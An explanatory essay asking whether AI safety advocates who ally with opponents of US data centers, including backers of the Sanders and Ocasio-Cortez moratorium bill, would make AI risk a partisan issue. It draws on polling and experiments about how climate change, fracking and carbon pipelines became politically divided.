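# Would alliances with data center opponents make AI safety a partisan climate issue?

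## What is the worry, and who has voiced it?

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that store and process digital information. Data centers have existed for decades, and most of their work is for everyday services such as streaming, online shopping and banking. Over the past few years, artificial intelligence has set off a surge of construction in the United States, and opposition has surged in response. By mid-2026, more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centers, according to the environmental news site Grist. They complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks. Many want a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving, connecting or building data centers, or at least the largest ("hyperscale") ones.

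AI safety, a separate cause from opposition to data centers, is work and advocacy aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI risk is the possibility of that harm, not the effects of a data center on its neighbors. Some people who work on AI safety want to join the campaigns against data centers anyway, because a halt to building might slow AI down. Others fear that the association would make AI risk look like a cause of the environmental left and lose Republican support for addressing it.

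### Why AI safety advocates care about buildings

Developers make AI models more capable partly by training them with more computing power, which means running very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. Andy Masley, a writer on AI and the environment who suspects that the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, estimates that companies train the most advanced models at "maybe a dozen" campuses. People who want to slow the development of those models therefore have physical sites to target.

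Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the technology-policy group Public Knowledge, describes the plan in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* as a "double-bank shot" that would regulate buildings to limit computing, and limit computing to hold back capabilities. She doubts it would work. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but the regional build-out continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If she is right, AI safety advocates would be taking a political risk for very little delay.

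The political risk depends on what "alliance" means. In its closest form, the two movements write one bill with both sets of demands. They might instead hold a joint rally, or an AI safety group might endorse a moratorium that somebody else drafted. An advocate could also ask a friendly county commissioner to add a clause on untested AI models to a local building ban. In the loosest form, the two sides work separately and share only an opponent. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, came close to this when he used the moratorium as leverage without backing it. He warned that the White House was betting too heavily on limited measures, and that if those fell short, "plan B is Bernie at the moment," in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

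Skeptics fear *partisan coding*, the public's sense that a cause belongs to one party or political camp, regardless of its content. A halt to construction is easy to code as left-wing and could be labeled *degrowth*, the view that rich economies should deliberately produce and consume less for ecological and social reasons. The label is somewhat plausible on the surface because CASSE, an organization that campaigns for an economy of stable size, wrote favorably about the idea in *Sanders Proposes Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. But CASSE also pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to slow AI down, not shut it down for good. The bill Sanders later wrote calls for sharing the wealth from AI among more people and does not call for shrinking the economy.

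### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, endorsed a national data center moratorium in December 2025. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so and that he cited jobs and children's development. Days earlier, more than 230 progressive groups had asked Congress for the same thing in a letter about economic, environmental, climate and water security. The environmental organization Food and Water Watch organized the letter and later advised Sanders's office on the moratorium, according to Mother Jones (2026).

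On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, though those already operating could keep running. A site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Purser objects that ordinary cloud and business facilities also meet this second test.

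The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more further laws that expressly end it and that guarantee all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains, through policies that prevent job losses from AI and through a distribution of AI companies' wealth to the public.
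- Any data center built afterwards leaves consumers' utility bills no higher, does not worsen climate change or harm the environment, has the consent of the affected community, takes no government subsidy and creates union jobs.

A separate section of the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. This matters a good deal to AI safety advocates because it is meant to address the objection that companies would build abroad instead.

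Catastrophic risk appears in the bill's opening section, the findings, which give the bill's reasons. The first list has ten entries, each about a prominent figure in technology or business. It includes Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon" and an estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. Most of the other entries concern jobs. A second list collects calls for regulation or a pause, including the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months and a later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Electricity comes up once in the findings, in an entry on a Meta data center in Louisiana, and household bills, water and climate do not come up.

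A later provision would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering water, energy, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, subsidies and more. None of the required items concerns the AI models that the data center trains or runs.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with Sanders. On June 24 she introduced the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed Sanders as the Senate bill's only sponsor and showed the bill in the Commerce Committee, where it had gone the day he introduced it.

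### Did Sanders lead with AI risk or with electricity bills?

Purser accepts that Sanders is sincere about AI risk. She objects that he opened his public case with the environment and electricity costs, moved on to jobs, and reached AI safety last. She took this order as a sign that ordinary opposition to local construction was really driving the proposal, and she called the bill "a progressive policy grab bag".

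A reader objected in the comments at Asterisk that Purser had relied on an old press release. The reader was right about the date. Bernie Sanders's Senate office published *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* on February 23, a month before the bill, in response to a moratorium in Denver. That statement follows the order Purser describes, but the office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The reader added that the export controls made the proposal the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering.

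Purser replied that she had chosen the public statement on purpose. She agreed that the bill's findings lead with extinction, but said that Sanders's public message led with other concerns and that the bill's operative provisions focused just as heavily on labor and resources.

The reader has the stronger argument about the public message. The March 25 press release was as public as the February one, and in a speech the evening before, which Mother Jones quoted, Sanders changed the order of his concerns, putting workers first, safe AI second, and the environment and electric bills last. Purser's point mostly holds for the operative text, since only one of the conditions for lifting the halt deals with the safety of AI itself. But that condition, federal approval before AI is released, would give the government more control over AI companies' business than anything the bill requires of their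 data centers.

Another reader defended the mixture as deliberate coalition building. The reader argued that people who come because of their electric bills hear about AI risk from someone who takes those bills seriously, and may listen. The reader's model was the movement for more housing construction, in which developers, free-market enthusiasts and some socialists work together even though they cannot stand one another.

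### The fear, step by step

Some of the sharpest criticism of the proposed data center moratorium in March 2026 came from people in the AI safety community who think Sanders is right about superintelligence. They argue that a moratorium would be temporary, existing data centers would keep running, and companies would put their money into better research with the chips they had, so even a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only some months. They see a large possible loss in exchange for that small gain, because much of the public associates a data center moratorium with water and power, whatever Sanders says about extinction. Opponents could then present every later proposal to regulate AI as left-wing environmentalism in safety language, even proposals unrelated to data centers. These critics would rather use their political influence to build a nonpartisan coalition and,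 eventually, secure an international treaty against superintelligence. They do allow for a better outcome, in which the bill fails to pass but leads people to see a pause as a real possibility.

Purser voices the same fear, writing that a moratorium led by progressives "could cement AI safety as a 'left' issue". She also allows that it might instead push Republicans to think harder about governing AI.

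The fear is a chain of four claims:

1. The public, or at least the Republican part of it, sees opposition to data centers as left-wing.
2. People come to see AI safety as part of that opposition.
3. Republicans who were open to AI safety turn away from it.
4. Laws that need votes from both parties fail.

All four claims have to be true for the fear to come true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance. At those odds, the confident version of the fear looks overstated, but the risk is still worth worrying about if the lost law is an important one.

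Each link has at least anecdotal support. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper, attributed the bill to two of the "most socialist-leaning members of Congress". *'Safe and Effective'*, an opinion piece on the right-wing site The Dossier, connects data centers to AI safety by treating the moratorium and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, as parts of one leftist scheme. A single polemic shows that opponents can make this connection, but it doesn't show that many people believe it. The piece also complains that Tegmark's ideas have made inroads in Republican-run Florida, which counts somewhat against the claim that Republicans turn away from AI safety.

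Humans First is an example of how conservatives might turn away. The group's chair is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. When it held protests against data centers in July 2026, liberals with anti-Trump signs turned up. Conservative outlets disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a front aligned with the left, Axios reported in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). If loyal Trump supporters can attract that charge, an AI safety group with no conservative credentials could attract it more easily.

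Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Neither party can usually supply that alone. A state with one party in full control can pass an AI law without the other, so the last claim applies most strongly in Washington. The bipartisan support at stake there does exist. In 2025, union leaders, religious conservatives, left-wing Democrats such as Sanders, and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed a provision to block state AI laws, as Transformer recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

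Sanders could tie AI risk to the left even without the data center issue. On September 3 he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, with the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus as cosponsor, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Republicans become less supportive of AI safety after that, the data center alliance may not be the reason.

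### The reply: the opposition already has both parties in it

Those who favor an alliance deny the first claim, on which the others depend. Mother Jones notes that Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Thomas Massie and Greene questioned the build-out before Sanders did, and that Republicans introduced the moratorium bill in Oklahoma. According to Gallup figures cited by Grist, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans oppose AI data centers in their area. The *party gap*, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view, is thus 12 percentage points, with a clear majority opposed in both parties. President Trump has defended data centers as needing "some PR help", but *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan was backing a one-year moratorium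 while most Democratic presidential hopefuls avoided the subject. An essay in The New Republic, *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, goes further, arguing that rural Republicans' opposition comes from an older conviction about outside capital and borrows nothing from progressives.

This reply is strong for 2026, but it is less clear that it will hold for 2028, and some of the people closest to the fight doubt it. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch told Grist that the moment reminded him of the early campaign against fracking for natural gas, when many Republicans were angry too, before the issue slowly became partisan.

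The reply also fits the opposition as a whole better than the federal bill, S. 4214. Every sponsor of that bill is a Democrat or caucuses with the Democrats, and most Republicans would find its demands on wealth, unions and climate hard to support. An AI safety group that testified for the Oklahoma moratorium would be working with quite different allies from one that endorsed the federal bill.

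## How does an issue become partisan?

Most people have no firm opinion about a new policy question, so they take sides based on signals from politicians, parties and commentators they already trust. Political scientists call these signals *elite cues*. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), a review of the research, describes cues as shortcuts that people use on subjects they can't easily judge for themselves, often without much regard for accuracy.

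An issue that ends up partisan usually goes through something like these steps:

1. Activists press their party to take up the issue, and the two parties' leaders take opposite sides.
2. News coverage turns to the politicians, so people who follow the news learn where each party stands.
3. Voters adopt their own party's position, or reject a position because the other party holds it.
4. Dissenters become rare. Politicians who break with their party risk losing a primary, and activists who feel out of place drop out.

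The result is *party sorting*, in which opinion on the issue lines up with party, either because people changed their minds or because they changed parties. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, describe sorting as mostly top-down, with officials and activists moving first and voters following. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that the climate agenda in Congress also adapted to news stories and outside events.

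People can become partisan about an issue by following their own party or by recoiling from the other one. If Republicans only follow Republican leaders, Sanders's support for AI safety does little harm as long as those leaders stay friendly or quiet. If Republicans also recoil from Democrats and their allies, his prominence could do harm even if no Republican leader attacked AI safety.

### How climate change split the parties

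Environmental protection was not always a left-wing cause in the United States. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed several of the country's most important environmental laws. *Climate-Change Views*, Dunlap's 2008 analysis for the polling company Gallup, traces how that changed. Democrats and Republicans in Congress had voted somewhat differently on the environment since 1970, and the difference became much more noticeable after Republicans took the House in 1994. Voters were slower to divide. Support for more environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans until the mid-1990s, and this gap began to widen in the late 1990s.

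In 1997, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the evidence for global warming and the proposals to limit it. Yet in a Gallup poll that year, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun.

The table below follows the same question up to 2026. The early figures come from Dunlap and from McCright and Dunlap. The later ones come from Gallup (2013), a 2018 Gallup report, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which covers March 2026.

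| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Dunlap |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | Dunlap |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2013 | about 67% | 39% | about 28 | Gallup |
| 2018 | 82% | 34% | 48 | Gallup |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |

Democrats moved further than Republicans. Between 1997 and 2026 the party gap changed by 55 points, 36 from Democrats becoming more likely to say yes and 19 from Republicans becoming less likely to. Republicans moved more on a different question, whether humans are the main cause of warming. The share of Republicans who said yes fell from 52 percent in 2001 to 28 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 72 to 90. Since a gap can grow just because Democrats become more supportive, AI safety advocates who need Republican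 votes should watch Republican support as well as the gap.

The gap also shrank for a while after 2010, and Republican opinion has recovered at other times. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity for climate change rose from 35 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic* (2016), but the increase didn't last.

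McCright and Dunlap tested whether the parties had really moved apart, or whether differences in age, income, religion and so on could explain the pattern. They pooled ten Gallup polls, one from each March between 2001 and 2010, with 1,000 to 1,060 adults in each. They looked at four questions: whether warming had begun, whether humans were causing it, whether the respondent worried about it a great deal, and whether it would seriously threaten the respondent's way of life. For each one they estimated a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds that a person gives a particular answer. In simplified form:

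log-odds of "yes" = a + b × party + c × year + d × (party × year) + other traits

Party runs from 1 for Republicans to 5 for Democrats. A positive *d* means the parties moved apart over the decade, and *d* was positive and statistically significant for all four questions. On whether warming had begun, *d* was 0.037 per year. Combined with the rest of the model, this implies that a Democrat's odds of saying yes were about 1.2 times those of an otherwise similar Republican in 2001, and about 4.6 times in 2010.

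Their other main finding fits the theory of elite cues better than the trend alone does. Among Democrats, 79 percent of those who claimed to understand global warming very well said it had begun, against 62 percent of the rest. Among Republicans the pattern reversed, and 37 percent of the confident group said it had begun, against 44 percent of the rest. The parties were therefore furthest apart among people who felt best informed, as we would expect if people learn about climate change mainly from their own side's politicians and media.

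Two later papers report similar evidence. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and concluded that party sorting seemed to occur only as people became familiar with elite cues. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. A general conservative distrust of science would not explain that difference.

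McCright and Dunlap inferred the cues rather than measuring them, which weakens their analysis. Gallup also interviewed different people each year, so the data can't separate Republicans who became skeptical from skeptics who became Republicans.

### Did Democrats put Republicans off?

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) did try to measure the cues. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate skepticism, quarterly for 2001 to 2014 and yearly for 1986 to 2014. They then used software to analyze news coverage and track possible causes of skepticism over the same period, including messages from each party's politicians.

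Cues from Democrats were the most consistent predictor of Republican climate skepticism. When Democrats featured more in climate news, Republican skepticism tended to rise afterwards. Changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues, according to Big Think, a science and ideas website. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Merkley and Stecula also found that Republicans became more skeptical after seeing Democratic politicians endorse climate science.

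The two researchers gave more detail in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes the environmental movement. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of Kyoto and in more than half by 2014. Democrats supplied most of the messages, and at least 90 percent of theirs favored climate science or policy. Republicans appeared less and less, and their message was mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. The share opposing climate science or policy passed 40 percent only in Barack Obama's second term.

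Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, is their main example. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, when 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. In 2007 he featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change.

Merkley and Stecula make a good case that backlash against the other party is real, but they go too far in saying that politicians and parties "dwarfed" industry and its allies as a cause of climate denial. Timing alone can't rule out a third factor. For example, the prospect of an expensive climate law might make Democrats talk more about the climate and make Republicans more doubtful. The experiment helps with this problem, but its participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and are not a representative sample of the public.

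Another problem with the Gore example is that some of what looks like a reaction to Democrats may be loyalty to conservative commentators. A Republican who watched Fox News in 2007 probably heard Gore's message alongside commentary from hosts and guests, and the essay itself says that Fox was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the scientific consensus. Dunlap puts more weight on those commentators, and thinks their campaign against Gore and other climate advocates helped turn Republican leaders into skeptics.

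Both accounts have much the same practical implication for AI safety. A famous politician whom Republicans dislike is a risky messenger, and more so if conservative media cover him often. Merkley and Stecula add that attention itself is a risk, because an issue that becomes prominent tends to attract politicians, who then take opposite sides. This is a problem for supporters of an alliance with data center opponents, since attention is much of what they hope to gain from it.

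### Fracking

Fracking (hydraulic fracturing) forces water into underground rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Like data centers, it brought noise, heavy industry and worries about water to places not used to them, and its early opponents included many Republicans.

In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, a university city on top of a large gas field, banned fracking inside the city limits, with about 59 percent in favor. On the same day, Texans elected Greg Abbott, a Republican, as governor by about 20 points. Denton is more liberal than the county around it, but the ban probably needed some Republican votes to reach 59 percent. The following May, Abbott signed House Bill 40, which gave the state control over most oil and gas regulation and left cities limited powers over matters such as noise and traffic. Denton repealed its ban a month later. Some Democratic legislators also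 voted for the bill, so the override owed at least as much to the oil and gas industry's importance in Texas as to party loyalty.

New York, by contrast, became the first state with underground gas reserves to ban fracking in December 2014. Beauchamp, who worked on that campaign, expected other states to follow. Instead, according to Grist, industry lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign as an environmentalist scheme that would cut energy production and hurt working-class communities. Only five states now ban fracking. Support for the bans was not entirely partisan, since Maryland's Republican governor, Larry Hogan, signed his state's ban in 2017. But by the 2020 presidential race, the parties were clearly split nationally. Kamala Harris promised in 2019 to ban fracking, and Trump was still using the promise against her in 2024.

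Fracking probably became partisan so quickly because it became linked to climate change, which already divided the parties. Disputes about a town's water turned into disputes about whether the country should produce fossil fuels at all, and most voters already knew where their party stood on that.

Several commentators have compared data centers with fracking. *Is AI the new fracking?*, a Financial Times column by Foroohar (2026), is mainly about local resistance and its cost to investors. She cites an estimate that opposition stopped or stalled $156 billion of projects in 2025. *Luddites are winning the data center debate*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, likens the "panic" over data centers to the one over fracking, and accuses New York of relying on junk science in its fracking ban. The article gives conservative readers a cue that opposing data centers is the same kind of mistake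 as opposing fracking.

Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares data centers to fossil fuel infrastructure. People oppose local data centers partly because they fear AI, just as they oppose local fossil fuel projects partly because they fear climate change. But opposition to data centers has grown faster and spread more widely, according to the article. In three months in 2026, Governor Abbott, who overrode Denton's fracking ban, went from welcoming data centers to pausing them while Texas considers new rules.

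Partisanship did not end all restrictions on fracking. Kevin Book, an energy analyst quoted by Axios, said that states responded with stricter regulation and in some cases higher taxes, while the industry carried on. Opponents of data centers might get a similar result. That would be a decent outcome for people worried about their water or bills, but it would do little for people who want to slow AI down.

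### Carbon dioxide pipelines

In 2021 Summit Carbon Solutions proposed a pipeline network across five Midwestern states to carry carbon dioxide from ethanol plants to North Dakota for underground storage. Many farmers refused to let the pipeline cross their land, and the company sought to use eminent domain, the legal power to take or use private land in return for payment.

The farmers, many of them conservative, were allied with the Iowa chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and with the Bold Alliance. Bold Alliance co-founder Jane Kleeb chairs the Nebraska Democratic Party, led opposition to the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and now campaigns on data centers. These ties didn't ruin the farmers' cause among Republicans, which suggests that association with the left isn't enough to ruin a cause.

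Opposition to carbon dioxide pipelines did not become partisan in South Dakota or Iowa. In November 2024, South Dakotans voted heavily for Trump and, on the same ballot, rejected a law that would have limited counties' power over the pipelines. In March 2025 their Republican governor, Larry Rhoden, signed a ban on using eminent domain to build them. Iowa's Republican-controlled legislature also passed restrictions that May with votes from both parties, though Kim Reynolds, the Republican governor, vetoed them. In a 2023 Iowa Poll for the Des Moines Register, nearly four in five Iowans opposed using eminent domain for the pipelines, including large majorities of both parties.

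The opposition held together partly because voters could get very little guidance from party labels. The ethanol industry and a major Republican donor backed the project, while Republican legislators led the fight against it. In states where Republicans hold most offices, they argued largely among themselves and settled some of the dispute in their primaries.

People on both sides of the usual climate argument also had reasons to oppose the pipelines. Conservatives could object to a climate subsidy, since the pipelines depended on a federal tax credit that Democrats had increased in their 2022 climate law. Environmentalists could object that the project would keep ethanol plants in business. They could work together without agreeing about global warming, as long as they agreed that a private company should not be able to force its way onto someone's farm. Property rights had been a conservative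 cause long before the pipelines were proposed.

The example is encouraging for an alliance, but the demand was narrow, and neither national party made the pipelines a major campaign issue. The coalition never went through the kind of national campaign that split people over fracking.

### What would show that data centers are going the same way?

The current party gap on data centers is a poor guide to how partisan the issue will become. Gallup found a 12-point gap on local data centers, about the same as the 11-point gap on global warming in 2001, which nearly quadrupled by 2010. The comparison is loose because majorities of both parties oppose data centers near them, but it shows that a small early gap can grow. Voters may also take years to adopt their leaders' positions, so polls from a single election season could miss the change.

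The behavior of Republican officials is a better early sign. If data centers follow the path of fracking, officials like Abbott will drop their restrictions or stop talking about them while national Democrats campaign harder. If data centers follow the path of the pipelines, Republicans will keep fighting one another over them, including in primaries. The evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed. Abbott's pause means that prominent Republicans are still on both sides. But Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats, has been advising the party's 2028 presidential hopefuls to blame Trump and Republicans for data centers, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026).

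What a coalition demands probably matters as well. The pipeline coalition asked for protection from one specific abuse, while the national campaign against fracking eventually sought to end an industry. If this difference matters, we would expect Republicans to keep supporting bills about who pays for electricity or whether a county can reject a data center, but gradually withdraw support for open-ended national moratoria. Polls that only measure whether people want a data center nearby could easily miss this split.

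A third warning sign would be a shift in the main argument from electricity bills and land to emissions. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that in a decade of Pew Research Center polling, the party gap on whether the federal government should do more about climate change has never fallen below 51 points. Campaigners who make data centers mainly a climate issue would tie a cause with support in both parties to one of the most divided subjects in American politics. Some Democrats are already moving toward arguments about pollution, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Local pollution differs from global warming, and residents of either party can dislike a gas turbine next door, but arguing about pollution is a step toward making data centers a climate issue.

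Three cases, picked because they resemble data centers, can't show which of these conditions matters most. They are also a better guide to data centers than to AI risk. Merkley and Stecula argue that elite cues have the most influence on new, complex issues that are remote from daily life. People can hear a data center's fans and read their own electricity bills, so they don't need a politician to tell them whether they mind. Almost nobody can check a claim about losing control of advanced AI that way. In this respect AI risk looks more like climate change in the 1990s than like a pipeline across a farm, so it could become partisan even if opposition to data centers stays bipartisan.

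## Does association with one camp put off the other?

Polls can show that Republicans turned against a cause after Democrats took it up, but they can't easily show that the Democrats were the reason. Experiments are better for that. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of a group about an association (for example, that Democrats wrote a certain bill), then compare the two halves' opinions. Because the halves were chosen at random, a large difference between them is most likely due to the association. When an association changes people's opinion of a separate subject, the change is called a *spillover*.

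The worry that these alliances would make AI safety partisan assumes that Republicans would turn against AI safety if it were associated with data center opponents. There seems to be no published experiment on exactly this, but researchers have tested the effects of association with environmentalism, political parties and disruptive protesters.

### Environmental labels

In *Political ideology affects energy-efficiency attitudes and choices*, Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick (2013) gave about 200 American adults $2 each to spend on either an ordinary light bulb or an energy-efficient one. Everyone read about the money the efficient bulb would save, and for some people that bulb also had a sticker that said "protect the environment". When the efficient bulb cost more, conservatives were less likely to buy it with the sticker than without it. When both bulbs cost the same, nearly everyone bought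 the efficient one, with or without the sticker.

This is close to what skeptics of an alliance expect, since a green label put some conservatives off a bulb they would otherwise have bought. But the label only mattered when the bulb cost more. If the same is true of laws, a green label would do the most harm to an AI law that people already thought was expensive.

There isn't much other evidence on labels. A later paper on carbon labels for food, *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels?*, counted only one earlier experiment on ideology and environmental labels in which people made real choices, and that one was about light bulbs. Trials of other environmental messages have had mixed results, so conservatives don't reliably react against them. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a review of field experiments on energy use, cites one study in which liberals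 responded more strongly than conservatives to messages about what other people do to conserve energy, and another, on home energy audits, that found no difference by ideology.

### Party sponsors

Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, asked liberal and conservative undergraduates to judge either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party in Congress backed the policy, they mostly sided with their own party, even if that meant liberals endorsing harsh cuts or conservatives endorsing generous benefits. They also tended to deny that the party had influenced them.

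In *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018) varied whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported a climate policy proposal. People in each party liked the proposal better when their own party supported it.

Other research suggests that Cohen's result does not apply to every policy. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) gave people more information about what a policy would do. They still responded to party cues, but the policy's content affected them at least as much. This is fairly hopeful for AI safety because advocates can explain what a law does, but less so if most voters only hear headlines that name a senator.

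These experiments don't separate following one's own party from reacting against the other. Nicholson (2012) did so in *Polarizing Cues*, using endorsements by John McCain and Barack Obama during the 2008 presidential campaign. Each party's supporters turned against a policy when the other party's candidate endorsed it, but did not become noticeably more favorable when their own candidate did. Party labels had a weaker effect of this kind than named politicians. Merkley and Stecula's experiment on climate science suggests a similar pattern.

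If Nicholson is right, an AI bill that voters know as the Sanders bill would put off more Republicans than one that voters only know has Democratic support. But all of these experiments measured opinions of the policy that the politician or party had endorsed. They show that Sanders could reduce Republican support for his own moratorium bill, but not that he would reduce support for a different AI bill with a Republican sponsor, which is what AI safety advocates most need to know.

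### *Nature* endorses Biden

The best evidence on whether the damage spreads comes from the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, largely because of Trump's handling of COVID-19. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how people reacted to the endorsement. He surveyed 4,260 American adults in July and August 2021 and analyzed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump. A random half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot from the journal's website. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

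The table below shows how far the endorsement moved each group's answers, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. Researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Asks to read *Nature* on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
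| U.S. scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| U.S. scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

All the effects on Trump supporters are statistically significant except the one on climate change. Among Biden supporters, only the first effect is significant. The endorsement therefore greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and raised Biden supporters' trust very little. It also did almost nothing to help Biden, since it did not detectably change what people thought of him or Trump.

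The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, and people could pick *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these or nothing. Among Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement, 37 percent asked for the *Nature* article. Seeing the endorsement lowered that share by 14 percentage points, while the Delta variant was spreading and people had good reason to want the information.

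The damage was greatest for the journal itself, much smaller for scientists in general, and undetectable for a scientific claim the journal had made on another subject. If AI safety works the same way, an organization that takes a partisan side would lose much of its credibility with Republicans, other AI safety organizations would lose a little, and belief in AI risk would hardly change.

The last part of that comparison is the weakest. Most Trump supporters had heard about climate change for decades before the survey, so one more message probably had little chance of changing their minds. AI risk is much less familiar, so opinions about it may be easier to change.

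AI safety groups also have more trust to lose among Republicans if Republicans currently see them as neutral rather than left-wing. Before showing participants the message, Zhang asked how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had. This suggests that people were learning something new about the journal, rather than just reacting to the mention of an election.

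Joining a campaign against data centers is different from endorsing a presidential candidate, though. Zhang contrasts his result with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in which a climate scientist lost little or no credibility when he argued for particular climate policies. Endorsing a moratorium is closer to that scientist's advocacy, while appearing on stage with Sanders would be closer to *Nature*'s endorsement, especially in an election year. An AI safety group could reduce the risk by supporting a policy without supporting the politician who proposed it.

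Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin checked Zhang's work for the Institute for Replication and got the same results from his data, apart from a few trivial differences (*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*). Their check makes a calculation error unlikely, but they didn't repeat the experiment on new people. Zhang measured opinions only once, right after people had read the message, so nobody knows how long the distrust lasted. He left open whether organizations other than scientific journals would lose trust in the same way.

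### Disruptive protest

An alliance would also associate AI safety groups with their allies' behavior. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests that were either moderate or extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The protesters included animal rights activists and opponents of Trump and of abortion. People supported a movement less when its protesters were more extreme. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less, mainly because they identified less with the protesters.

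These effects were largely the same across ideologies. An AI safety group whose allies blocked a construction site could therefore lose support among both Democrats and Republicans. This would be a reason to avoid some allies, but it would not make AI safety a partisan issue.

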